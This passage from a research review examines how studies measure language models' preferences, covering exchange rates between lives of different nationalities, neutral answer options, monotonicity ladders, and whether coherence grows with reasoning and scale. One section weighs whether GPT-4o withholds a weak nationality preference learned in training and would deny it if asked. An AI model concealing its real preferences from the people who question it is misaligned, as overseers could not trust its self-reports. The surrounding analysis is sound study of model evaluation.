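In the same discussion, the first author said that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the group let models reason before answering, and that these results would soon be added to the paper. The first author also accepted that models do not have a single utility function. The value a model assigns to an outcome would depend on how much computation it can use to reason about that outcome.

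The first author compared this to the distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On this view, the one-letter answers would show a model's quick values, and the answers after reasoning would show its considered ones. Both sets of values could be coherent, each with a different utility function.

The conference version of Mazeika and colleagues contains no results on reasoning and exchange rates, so it doesn't show how close to 1 the rates came, or in which models. One later commenter concluded that the whole effect disappears in reasoning models. The first author's remark doesn't imply that, since a rate could fall from ten to two and still be far from 1.

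The Center for AI Safety's later work doesn't fill this gap. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The Center turned off the models' thinking mode but asked for a brief reason before each choice. For countries, it asked whose growing influence the model would welcome more, and which country the model trusted more to be a force for good. The resulting ranking includes no exchange rates between the lives of different countries' citizens and no comparison with answers given without a reason.

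Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments*, compared the same models with and without reasoning. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios, three times in each mode. The set included ten scenarios that each came in three versions, differing only in details such as nationality, race, religion or age. Madur counted how many of the ten got different verdicts in different versions. With reasoning, the number fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at one, and no model became less consistent.

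These results fit the first author's remark, but each change amounts to one or two scenarios. Verdicts with two possible answers can also miss changes in exchange rates. If a model's rate between two groups fell from ten to two, it would still choose the same group whenever the numbers were equal. Claude's results are particularly weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because it averaged only 33 reasoning tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

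Reasoning can also lead a model away from equal treatment. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested prompts that included something favouring one group, such as a survey result or the user's own preference. Sometimes the model chose the other group instead. In one case it saved nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans, and in such cases the models' rationales referred to avoiding discrimination. When the groups differed by age, by contrast, the model often switched to whichever option saved more lives.

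Choosing nine Nigerians over ten Americans requires a rate of only slightly more than 1.1 American lives per Nigerian life, so the choice is compatible with rates much closer to 1. But it suggests that the result of reasoning depends on which principle the model applies. Counting every life equally should bring the rate close to 1, while avoiding the appearance of favouring Americans can leave it on the same side of 1 as in the original experiment. However, the prompts in these cases deliberately pressured the model, and a neutral question might lead to different reasoning.

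Reasoning may affect the rates in the same way as wording that states who would die under each option. A model that can reason before it answers may work out that saving one group means letting the other die. The difference between quick and considered values would then partly reflect how the model interpreted the question. Researchers could test this by using both wordings with and without reasoning. If reasoning mainly helps the model infer that the other group would die, it should bring the rates much closer to 1 with the original wording but change them little when the options already state who would die.

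## Letting the model say it is indifferent

Even when the question stated who would die, GPT-4o had to pick one of the two groups. A month after the preprint, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, added a "No preference" option, and GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

### One life against one life

The experiment used the 11 countries from the published chart. GPT-4o rated its preference between saving a person from one country (option A) and a person from another (option B), using one of two numbered scales. The five-point scale ran from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" at 3. The four-point scale left out the midpoint. Khan and colleagues asked about all 55 pairs in both orders, three times each at temperature 1, for 330 answers per scale.

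On the five-point scale, every answer was 3, so each country's average score was 0.50 on a range from 0 to 1. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. The two prompts differed only in whether they offered a midpoint, so offering it must have removed the differences between countries.

Khan and colleagues write that the high-level findings of the 2025 study do not replicate. That is fair for the finding that GPT-4o ranks lives by nationality, but every option saved just one person, so the answers can't be used to estimate a slope or an exchange rate. When each option saves one life, "No preference" is also the obvious answer for anyone who counts lives equally.

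Asking about unequal numbers of people would have been more revealing. If GPT-4o counted lives equally, it would choose ten Americans over one Japanese person. If it valued lives at the published rate, it would answer "No preference" to that question. If it used the midpoint to avoid comparing nationalities, it would answer "No preference" even for a thousand Americans against one Japanese person. Unequal numbers would also have tested whether GPT-4o had a habit of answering "3".

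The four-point ranking also needs a baseline. Each country's score is the average of 60 ratings. If GPT-4o had chosen at random between the two "Somewhat prefer" ratings, the highest and lowest of the 11 countries' scores would typically have differed by about 0.07, so differences of that size or smaller are not evidence of a ranking.

### Reversed scales and single letters

The case study is part of a wider set of tests on five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Khan and colleagues gave them 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life, each with four possible answers. In one test, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In another, they had the model reply with either the number alone or the full text of the answer. The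 presentation significantly changed all five models' answers.

The researchers judged the size of these changes by comparing them with the differences between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 between the 15 countries surveyed. Changing the format often moved a model's average by more than that. One step on a four-point scale is a third of the range, so the average shifts by 0.114 if the model moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. If a model always replied "2", reversing the scale would move its average much further, from 0.33 to 0.67.

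Results from a single format are therefore not enough to show that a model answers more like people in Japan than people in Germany. But the comparison with country averages doesn't show that models are less stable than people, because an average smooths out individual quirks and the design of a scale affects people's ratings too. To compare stability, researchers would have to reverse the scale for human respondents as well and measure how much their answers changed.

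The cover-letter test was less direct. GPT-4o rewrote job applications in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then either compared the two letters on one scale or rated each letter separately. Switching between these formats had modest effects of 0.025 to 0.168 on a scale from −1 to 1, and three of the six effects were statistically significant. Asking the models to give reasons in two or three sentences had effects of up to 0.770.

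The separate ratings clustered more closely around neutral than the direct comparisons did. Rating letters one at a time allows ties without offering a neutral option, since two letters can both get a 4. Putting them side by side draws attention to their differences.

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of points on the cover-letter scale, with effects of only 0.031 to 0.088. In the case study, adding a midpoint removed every difference between countries. Both results can be right, because Khan and colleagues' figures compare averages, and an average can stay the same while answers from both sides move to the middle. The share of neutral answers would have shown such a shift.

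### Manufactured or withheld

GPT-4o's neutral answers have two plausible explanations. It may have no preference between a Nigerian life and an American one, in which case the forced choice created an apparent preference by making the model choose on some other basis, such as the associations of a country's name. Or it may have a weak preference that it learned in training not to state, and the forced choice revealed it. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since they expect GPT-4o to deny favouring one country's people if asked outright.

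If the preference is manufactured, the ranking of countries should change with incidental features of the question. If it is withheld, the ranking should survive rewording and also show up in tasks that don't ask for a preference. But consistency is weaker evidence for a withheld preference than it looks. Someone who has to say which of two unfamiliar towns is nicer might always pick the softer-sounding name, however the question is worded, as long as the names stay the same. A good test would therefore change how the question describes the groups. The immigration questions did this unintentionally, and Claude Haiku 4.5's values for roughly the same people differed by a factor of at least 40.

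The two explanations also predict neutral answers in different places. If a model has learned to avoid ranking nationalities, it should choose the midpoint when comparing lives in two countries but not when comparing a kayak with a horse, even if its forced choices are equally close to an even split. If neutral answers only mark weak preferences, how evenly the forced choices split should predict them on any subject. The case study covered only countries, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

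GPT-4o's forced ranking of Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed the same under the explicit-cost wording, although the gaps shrank, so it isn't pure noise. Trhlik and colleagues found a similar mixture of consistency and dependence on the setting in other models. They asked which of two countries had better "vibes", cooler people or a more interesting culture. These questions have no right answer, but about 80% of the choices were the same in both option orders. Across the same five settings as in the utility experiment, the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries, out of 15 in total, moved by 1.9 positions on matters of taste, compared with 0.4 on democracy and life expectancy.

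A forced answer can therefore be regular without being fixed. This is consistent with a manufactured preference, if the model answers in a regular way when it has no preference, and with a weak withheld preference that the task can alter. The regularity does rule out the simplest version of the manufactured account, in which forced answers are random.

### Indifference as an even split

The study's first author had already defended forced choice in discussion of the preprint, arguing that behavioural economists use it routinely and that a neutral option would add nothing. On this view, averaging over both orders of the options already turns an indifferent model's answers into a 50–50 split, which a random utility model correctly treats as indifference.

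A forced choice can represent indifference, as the defence says. If GPT-4o is indifferent between one Japanese life and one American life, its forced answers about them should split evenly, their fitted utilities should be equal, and the exchange rate should be 1. With a slope of 0.5, a rate of ten requires a gap in utility of 1.15. If the variances are 0.5, GPT-4o then chooses the Japanese option in 87% of the forced choices, so it can't also be splitting evenly on that pair. A much flatter slope would make a rate of ten compatible with a nearly even split, but only because the number of lives would then hardly affect the choice.

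Order averaging removes a habit of breaking ties by letter, but not a habit of breaking them by country. If an indifferent model chose the Japanese option 80% of the time because of such a habit, the fitted gap would be 0.84. With a slope of 0.5, that gap would give a rate of 5.4.

Tie-breaking can't explain a steep exchange rate if the model favors one religion only when it is otherwise indifferent. Such a model would save 600 people rather than 500 whatever their religion, and the religion questions included numbers this close. Its exchange rate could then be at most 1.2, so an answer of "No preference" with one life on each side doesn't explain a rate of ten.

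One could try to save the defence by adding a neutral zone to the utility model. Suppose that the model answers "No preference" whenever the two utilities it draws differ by less than a threshold t. The probability that it chooses x becomes

P(x) = Φ( (μx − μy − t) / √(σx² + σy²) )

With a gap of 1.15 and variances of 0.5, t must be about 3.5 for "No preference" to come up 99% of the time. But at a slope of 0.5, saving a thousand Japanese people instead of one adds only 3.45 to the utility. The model would then express no preference about half the time when choosing between saving one person and saving a thousand from the same country. If GPT-4o reliably prefers to save the thousand, as seems very likely, this version fails too. A few questions would show whether it does.

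The group could instead argue that the model has a ranking even when it answers "No preference". That may be true, but it conflicts with the original defence. If the neutral answer is sincere, the forced answers should have split evenly, but if it is insincere, they reflect a preference and the even split is irrelevant.

Forced choice has an advantage over rating scales. Trhlik and colleagues note that models struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently, which they don't need to do when comparing two options. The results with reversed scales support this. But a question can allow indifference without a scale, by permitting the answers "A", "B" and "equal".

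### When models take the way out

In other experiments, models often ignore a neutral option. If they always chose it, GPT-4o's answers about countries would mean little. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and allowed them to flip a coin instead. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People chose the coin in all kinds of cases, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models did, but much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models.

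The subject of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the results for kidney patients and for countries. Many people think age and drinking are relevant to who gets a kidney, but few would say nationality is relevant to whose life is saved. A model that followed this view would choose between the patients and decline to choose between the countries. It could do so whether it was indifferent to nationality or had learned to hide a preference.

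Training can change how often a model says it is undecided. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 3,960 human decisions, including some where the person chose to flip a coin. None of the models chose the coin before training, but they often did afterwards. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The models had learned to express indecision, but not to recognize when people feel it. GPT-4o's uniform neutrality could have a similar origin, in which case it is weak evidence of how the model would otherwise compare the lives.

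How often a model is neutral also depends on whether it is answering a question or judging other people's answers. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. When the models answered directly and could choose a neutral answer, they were mostly neutral. When they judged two short arguments for opposite sides, they usually picked a winner, although they could declare a tie. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because one argument can be better even if the question is open. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o tended not to take a neutral position unless the prompt explicitly offered one. If it picks a side in a forced choice without raising neutrality as an option, that is therefore poor evidence that it has a preference.

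*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of neutral options. It asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. The models could also answer that the values deserved equal weight, or that it depended. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral. The neutral options always came last in the list, however, so a tendency to pick later letters could have raised these figures.

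The two neutral answers also mean different things. An answer of equal weight expresses indifference, while "it depends" is a sensible reply to a question that gives no details. Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "it depends", so a utility model that recorded both answers as an even split would wrongly treat it as indifferent.

Mahajan and colleagues also had the models choose between actions in 3,000 concrete dilemmas and ranked the values by those choices. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the ranking from forced answers about abstract values. When the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and then left them out, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The improvement suggests that many of the forced answers were noise, or reflected something peculiar to the abstract question. If stable preferences lay behind the neutral answers, leaving those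 pairs out should have discarded useful information.

This is the best evidence that forcing a choice creates preferences, but it is about abstract values, not lives. The result also depends on forcing a choice in the dilemmas. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many models' correlations fell to about zero or below, because few decisive choices were left to rank.

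### Rankings that allow ties

Once a model may call two outcomes equal, researchers need a ranking that allows ties. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, developed several methods for software such as a car's digital assistant. They present each pair in both orders and distinguish four replies: one option, the other, indifference, and no valid answer. In one method, each option scores a point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie. The 11 countries would all score the same on the five-point scale. Any set of scores can be put in order, so this method produces a transitive ranking even from contradictory answers. The ranking is therefore not evidence of coherence.

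Another of their methods puts options in the same tied group whenever chains of answers connect them in both directions. If a model calls the kayak equal to the horse and the horse equal to the parrot, all three are tied, even if the model always picks the kayak over the parrot. Two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, so this method loses a real preference that the threshold formula would keep.

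Counting invalid answers separately is useful even in a forced choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proposes an index of completeness, the probability that a model's reply is one of the permitted answers. If GPT-4o gave most of its probability to a refusal and the rest to "A" or "B", the fitted preference would be based on that small remainder.

One design in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) states the indifference in the prompt, so nobody has to guess whether it exists. The prompt describes a user who is, for example, indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model then either reports the user's stated preference, makes a forced choice for the user, or chooses from a menu that includes indifference. If it reports the indifference correctly but consistently picks muted finishes when forced, its choice can't reflect the user's preference.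 The same design would work for lives, with a donor who values people of every nationality equally. If GPT-4o still favoured Nigerians over Americans on that donor's behalf, its forced answers would contradict the indifference stated in the prompt.

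## Making one option better step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the wording and forced choice of the 2025 study but changed the outcomes. They rewrote 100 of the study's outcomes in seven versions, ranging from worse to better, and had models choose between each version and the same unrelated statements. A model that prefers an outcome to one of these statements should also prefer any better version of that outcome to the statement. On average, about 40% of the seven-version series contained at least one step where the better version did worse against the statements.

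### Why a reversal is a contradiction

Suppose a model prefers a kayak (A) to a horse (B), but prefers the horse to a better kayak (A+). If it also prefers the better kayak to the ordinary one, its preferences form a cycle, A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A+, like the earlier one with a kayak, a horse and a parrot. Nobody can say beforehand how a model should rank the kayak, horse and parrot, but almost everyone would rank A+ above A. Comparing each kayak with the horse is therefore enough to expose a contradiction.

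Ajayi and colleagues turn this into a requirement called strict monotonicity: a model must never choose an option less often after someone has improved it. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of answers going to the seven grades against one fixed statement, then

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

This condition is stricter than the argument about cycles supports. Say a model chooses the ordinary kayak over the horse 84% of the time and the better kayak over the horse 80% of the time. That violates strict monotonicity, but the model still usually prefers both kayaks to the horse, so there is no cycle. Thurstone's formula can predict such a drop if the model's view of the better kayak varies more. With the horse at mean 0 and variance 1, an ordinary kayak at mean 1 and variance 0 wins 84% of the time, and a better kayak at mean 1.2 and variance 1 wins 80%. Only a drop from above one half to below it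 makes the majority choices cyclic, so the project's website overstates the problem when it describes every reversal as a cycle.

### Building the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues call each series of seven a ladder. The fourth grade is always an outcome from the 2025 list, such as "A human is happy for ten minutes." In the lowest grade of this example, the person feels a flicker of contentment. In the highest, they are happier than they have ever been and laugh or cry involuntarily. The researchers left out outcomes they could not grade this way. Sums of money differ only in amount, a policy such as abolishing the Electoral College either happens or doesn't, and a 20% rise in the number of Hindus has no obviously better or worse version.

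Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six grades, and people picked out some ladders for rewriting. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders in three ways. A ladder passed the first check if GPT-5.5 chose the better grade in at least 95% of direct comparisons, and the second if it put all seven shuffled grades in exactly the intended order. For the third, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed anything besides the intended property. Only nine ladders clearly changed nothing else at any step and 22 failed, but the check was lenient, and the researchers kept the other 115 as inconclusive. One hundred ladders passed all three checks, so most of them may contain steps that change more than one thing.

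The researchers compared each grade with each of 30 fixed statements, such as "1 alligator is saved from death", running 20 trials per comparison, ten in each option order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how the seven grades of one ladder fared against one statement. They tested 16 configurations, nine without reasoning and seven with it.

The experiments used a temperature of 0, at which a model returns its most probable answer every time, apart from small technical variation. Repeating a prompt ten times therefore adds little to the first answer, and random sampling can't explain many of the reversals. The setting also exaggerates changes near a tie. If the probability of choosing the kayak falls from 51% to 49% in both option orders, the recorded share drops from 100% to 0%.

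### From 97.3% to 59.5%

When models compared two grades of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared grades with the fixed statements instead, only 59.5% of the curves had no reversals. That share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which has no assistant training, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. In one example, the assistant version of GLM-4.5 chose human happiness over saving an alligator less often at the fourth grade than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

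Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models contradict their own ordering of the grades. That ordering is a better standard than an outsider's view of what is good, but the two percentages are rates for different things. The 97.3% is for single comparisons, while the 59.5% is for sets of six steps that must all be in order. If the steps were independent, a rate of about 92% per step would be enough to produce the 59.5%. The score also depends on how many grades the researchers divide a ladder into. At the same rate per step, four grades would give 77% and thirteen would give 35%.

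The gap disappears if we also score the direct comparisons as all-or-nothing. Each ladder had 42 direct comparisons, and on average models got all of them right on 54% of ladders. The 97.3% accuracy on direct comparisons also includes easy pairs, such as the lowest grade against the highest. If every mistake had involved neighbouring grades, accuracy on neighbours would have been about 91%, close to the 92% per step on the curves.

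Some models do clearly contradict themselves, however. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ordered 70 of the 100 ladders perfectly in the direct comparisons, yet 58.7% of all its curves contained a reversal. Even if every curve from the other 30 ladders contained a reversal, at least 41% of the curves from the perfectly ordered ladders must have contained one too. Ministral 3B ordered only 12 ladders perfectly, so the same argument doesn't work for it, and its reversals may reflect trouble telling the grades apart.

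The tests may give different results because each comparison draws the model's attention to different features of the text. Two grades side by side differ mainly in how good they are. When a grade is compared with an alligator, other features of the text may matter more. For example, the fourth grade of the happiness ladder has seven words and the third has 22, because the fourth is the original outcome and the third is Opus's elaboration. Many ladders probably have a similar break in style at the fourth grade, and counting the reversals at each step would show whether reversals cluster there.

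*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is consistent with this account. It found that monotonicity held for every model, but it tested this by presenting a better portfolio alongside a worse one. That resembles the direct comparison of grades, on which the models in the ladder study also did well.

The reversals may also have little to do with values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found inconsistent choices even when models judged which of two cities had more people. Comparing a ladder of cities with rising populations against 30 fixed cities would provide a useful baseline. Testing human respondents, which Ajayi and colleagues did not do, would provide another, because people might also produce reversals if they had to compare each of seven levels of happiness with an alligator on separate occasions.

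### Why a utility function fits anyway

Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether the grades helped to predict choices. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings of a grade with a statement, then tested it on the rest:

P(ladder option chosen) = σ( α + β(t − 4) + γ_c )

Here t is the grade, from 1 to 7, γ_c allows for some statements being harder to beat than others, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers compared randomly drawn trials in which the model had chosen the ladder option with ones in which it had not, and scored the formula by how often it gave the first kind a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The formula averaged 91.8%, against 66.4% when they shuffled the grades, which left only the differences between statements to predict the model's choices.

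The grades evidently affect the models' choices in a fairly regular way, which is compatible with many reversals. A ladder has 210 pairings of a grade with a statement, so an error rate of 8%, as for GPT-4o's utilities in the 2025 study, would mean about 17 wrong predictions. A single choice out of place can put a reversal in a curve, so 17 could affect 17 of the ladder's 30 curves if each fell in a different curve. That would be 57% of the curves, more than the 40% that Ajayi and colleagues found on average.

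They credit Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, with the more general point that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Taken literally, this seems wrong, because no utility function can reproduce a cycle. But a random utility model treats the cycle as noise and still gives the best-fitting utilities. An analyst can also remove the cycle by redescribing the outcomes. If "a parrot when the alternative was a kayak" and "a parrot when the alternative was a horse" count as different outcomes, the model never compared the same outcome twice. The utilities then fit the choices perfectly, but they can't be used to predict choices between new pairs.

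Testing on held-out pairs rules out that trick, but those pairs still contain outcomes used in the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own mean and variance, so their fit makes no prediction about a better kayak until the model has compared it with another outcome. The ladders test whether the preferences extend to new outcomes in the direction anyone would expect.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses economic theory to explain the limits of such fits. If a finite set of choices satisfies the relevant axioms, at least one utility function accounts for all of them, and often many do. No further analysis of the same choices can then show that the chooser is irrational, so a stricter test needs new choices. In an earlier experiment that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 had to divide budgets between two goods. It averaged more than 0.997 on an index where 1 means essentially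 no contradictions, better than people in comparable experiments. But with two goods and few budgets, the model had limited opportunity to contradict itself.

High accuracy no longer distinguishes large models from small ones either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, with about nine billion parameters, reached 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%.

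Pooling answers can make a fit look even better. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, in six sets of scenarios, each presented in two orders. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model, set and order, the majority choices formed a single consistent ranking. Random choices would do this only about once in 400 attempts, so the models' choices were highly structured. When the researchers averaged all 12 results for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and those four rankings were almost identical. However, for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 results behind it.

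Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of aggregation. That description fits averaging across scenarios, since a model could reasonably rank loyalty differently in a mild case and a severe one. Averaging over option order is easier to defend, because position alone can produce cycles. Suppose the kayak, the horse and the parrot have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1. If each pair is always shown in that order, the kayak beats the horse, the horse beats the parrot and the parrot beats the kayak. Averaging over both orders recovers the ranking that the bonus hid. Ajayi and colleagues also averaged over order, so a constant bonus doesn't explain their reversals.

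### Curves that never rise

A model that chooses the fixed statement against all seven grades has a flat curve, which satisfies strict monotonicity. Passing this test can mean little. The imaginary respondent that always picks the longer text would pass when the fixed statement is "1 alligator is saved from death", because every grade of the happiness ladder is longer. Against a ten-word statement, it would choose the first three grades but reject the short fourth one, and so fail.

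A coherent model will also have flat curves when the statement is far better or far worse than anything on the ladder, so a flat curve doesn't show whether the model can keep the grades in order. This matters most for Opus 4.6, whose average curves barely rise. With reasoning, 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of the 16 configurations, which averaged 77.2%.

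This might have inflated Opus's score. If the other 42% of its curves were all flat, they passed automatically, and only 66% of its rising curves were free of reversals. The same worst case gives 74% for the assistant version of GLM-4.5 without reasoning, which Opus narrowly beats on the published score. These are lower limits, and the true figures could be much higher, but they leave the order at the top of the table uncertain. A sharper test would compare each ladder with statements close to it in value, so that a coherent model would have to switch from one side to the other somewhere along the ladder.

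### Reasoning helps some models

The study tested six models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves without reversals, no reasoning | Curves without reversals, reasoning | Significantly rising curves, no reasoning | Significantly rising curves, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
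| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning made a large difference in the GPT-5.4 family and very little in Opus and Nemotron. GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The models that gained most had started lowest, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning partly makes up for limited capacity. But limited capacity doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 gained far more than Nemotron. How OpenAI trained this family may matter more.

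Reasoning also reduced the share of rising curves in all six models, so some of the gains could come from flatter curves. Flatter curves can't explain all of Nano's gain, because at most 29% of its rising curves were free of reversals without reasoning and at least 46% were with it, whatever its other curves looked like. For the standard GPT-5.4, the share could be anywhere from 24% to 53% without reasoning and from 38% to 88% with it. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the published figures whether its rising curves became more orderly.

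The researchers also allowed different amounts of reasoning, capping output at 150 to 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and at 3,000 for the others. They discarded replies without a readable answer. If the lower cap cut off longer replies, the discarded ones may have come mainly from the hardest comparisons, which would make the GPT-5.4 models' results look better than they should.

Other evidence that reasoning increases coherence needs similar care. Andrews reports that models using more reasoning tokens comply much better with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which an agent's choices among gambles maximise expected utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests these axioms, but for two of them it tells the model to act as an agent that maximises money. Those two tests measure how well a model can apply a given goal, which reasoning should obviously help with, and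 reveal little about whether the model has stable preferences of its own. The ladders specify no goal, so the gain in GPT-5.4 Nano is more relevant, as are the reports that reasoning brought exchange rates closer to 1.

### Life, religion and freedom

Models were most coherent about life and species, where 68% of curves had no reversals without reasoning and 89% had none with it. They were least coherent about religion (40% without reasoning, 43% with it) and personal freedom (38% and 39%). With reasoning, GPT-5.4's share of curves without reversals rose from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

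Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. People argue about religion and freedom, but hardly anyone disputes that it is better to save more of a species. On this view, reasoning helps a model apply an ordering it has already learned, but can't create one where the training text conflicts. This would explain why reasoning helped most on the topics where models were already fairly coherent.

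The data include too few ladders to support this. The religion result comes from a single ladder, personal freedom from three, and life and species from four. Any odd wording in the religion ladder would affect all 30 of its curves in every model. US politics, with 29 ladders, would be a much better test because it includes both disputed and undisputed outcomes.

### Does coherence grow with scale?

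Mazeika and colleagues reported that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. In the ladder study, only the GPT-5.4 family allows a comparison between models of different sizes from one generation. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity rose from 25.3% in Nano to 54.1% in Mini, then fell to 41.3% in the standard model. Mini also scored highest with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model than GPT-5.4, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

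This is good evidence against a steady rise in strict monotonicity with model size, but results from one family can't show whether scale has any effect. Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, which could give a small model unusually regular preferences. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this as a reason for Mini's lead. In direct comparisons between grades, the larger models did choose the better grade more often, with rates of 95.8% for Nano, 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for the standard model, GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was not the best of the three at keeping to that order when the grades were compared with something else.

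Training a model to be an assistant might matter more than its size. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% and the assistant version 79.5%. Ajayi and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many characters and that later training selects one of them. But they calculated the base model's choices from its probabilities instead of collecting letter answers. This may have revealed small dips that the other models' answers would have hidden. Their explanation of the low score is also inconsistent. An appendix attributes it to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but a test for upward trends was significant for 87.4% of the base model's curves.

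*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also supports the scaling claim. It gave 20 models pairs of questions and let them choose which one to answer. Preference cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general capability index, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured one position. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, the correlation after this exclusion was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models.

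Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because cyclic choices are incoherent even when the position of the options causes them. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour. But Mazeika and colleagues wanted to show that value systems emerge with scale, and a weaker habit of picking the first option doesn't show that a model has values. The results for questions hold up fairly well against this objection, but those for professional tasks do not.

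These findings are compatible with the ladder study because the two tests measure different things. Three unrelated questions usually differ enough in appeal that a model can avoid a cycle just by having firm preferences. On a ladder, the model also has to keep small differences in order while the alternative stays fixed. More capable models seem to have firmer preferences between unrelated things, and that part of the 2025 result still stands. The ladder results cast doubt on whether the finer structure of those preferences also becomes more orderly as models become more capable.

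The exchange rates between lives depend on this finer structure. Saving one, ten or a hundred people from the same country forms a ladder, and its steps set the slope of the fitted curve. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that varied only in quantity, so they did not test such ladders directly. Models may order numbers more reliably than shades of happiness. But the 2025 code sometimes put sums of money in the wrong order, and a logarithmic curve fitted to such points would hide the reversal.

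## Putting the trade-off in money

Training text contains many prices but few comparisons between ten American lives and one Japanese life. So if models can keep the size of any trade-off steady when the question changes, they seem most likely to do so when the trade-off is against money. Two studies from 2026 let us check this, one with hotel rooms and the other with an hour of a person's time.

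### From choices to prices

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose hotel rooms for a user. The rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to US$420) and also differed in view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, access to the hotel's club and the use of a smartphone. The researchers paired all 480 possible rooms at random and asked the models to choose between the rooms in each of the 240 pairs at temperature 0, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer and never asking for a price.

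To get one, they fitted a logit model, a close relative of Thurstone's formula that builds each room's utility by adding up its features:

U = β_club × club + β_view × view + … + β_price × price

Higher prices make a room less attractive, so β_price is negative. The willingness to pay for a feature is the price rise that exactly cancels its benefit, which is the feature's coefficient divided by the size of the price coefficient. For GPT-4o, club access added 7.44 to a room's utility and every extra HK$1,000 took away 5.52:

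7.44 / 5.52 ≈ 1.35

So GPT-4o would be about equally likely to pick either of two otherwise identical rooms if the one with club access cost HK$1,350 (US$175) more.

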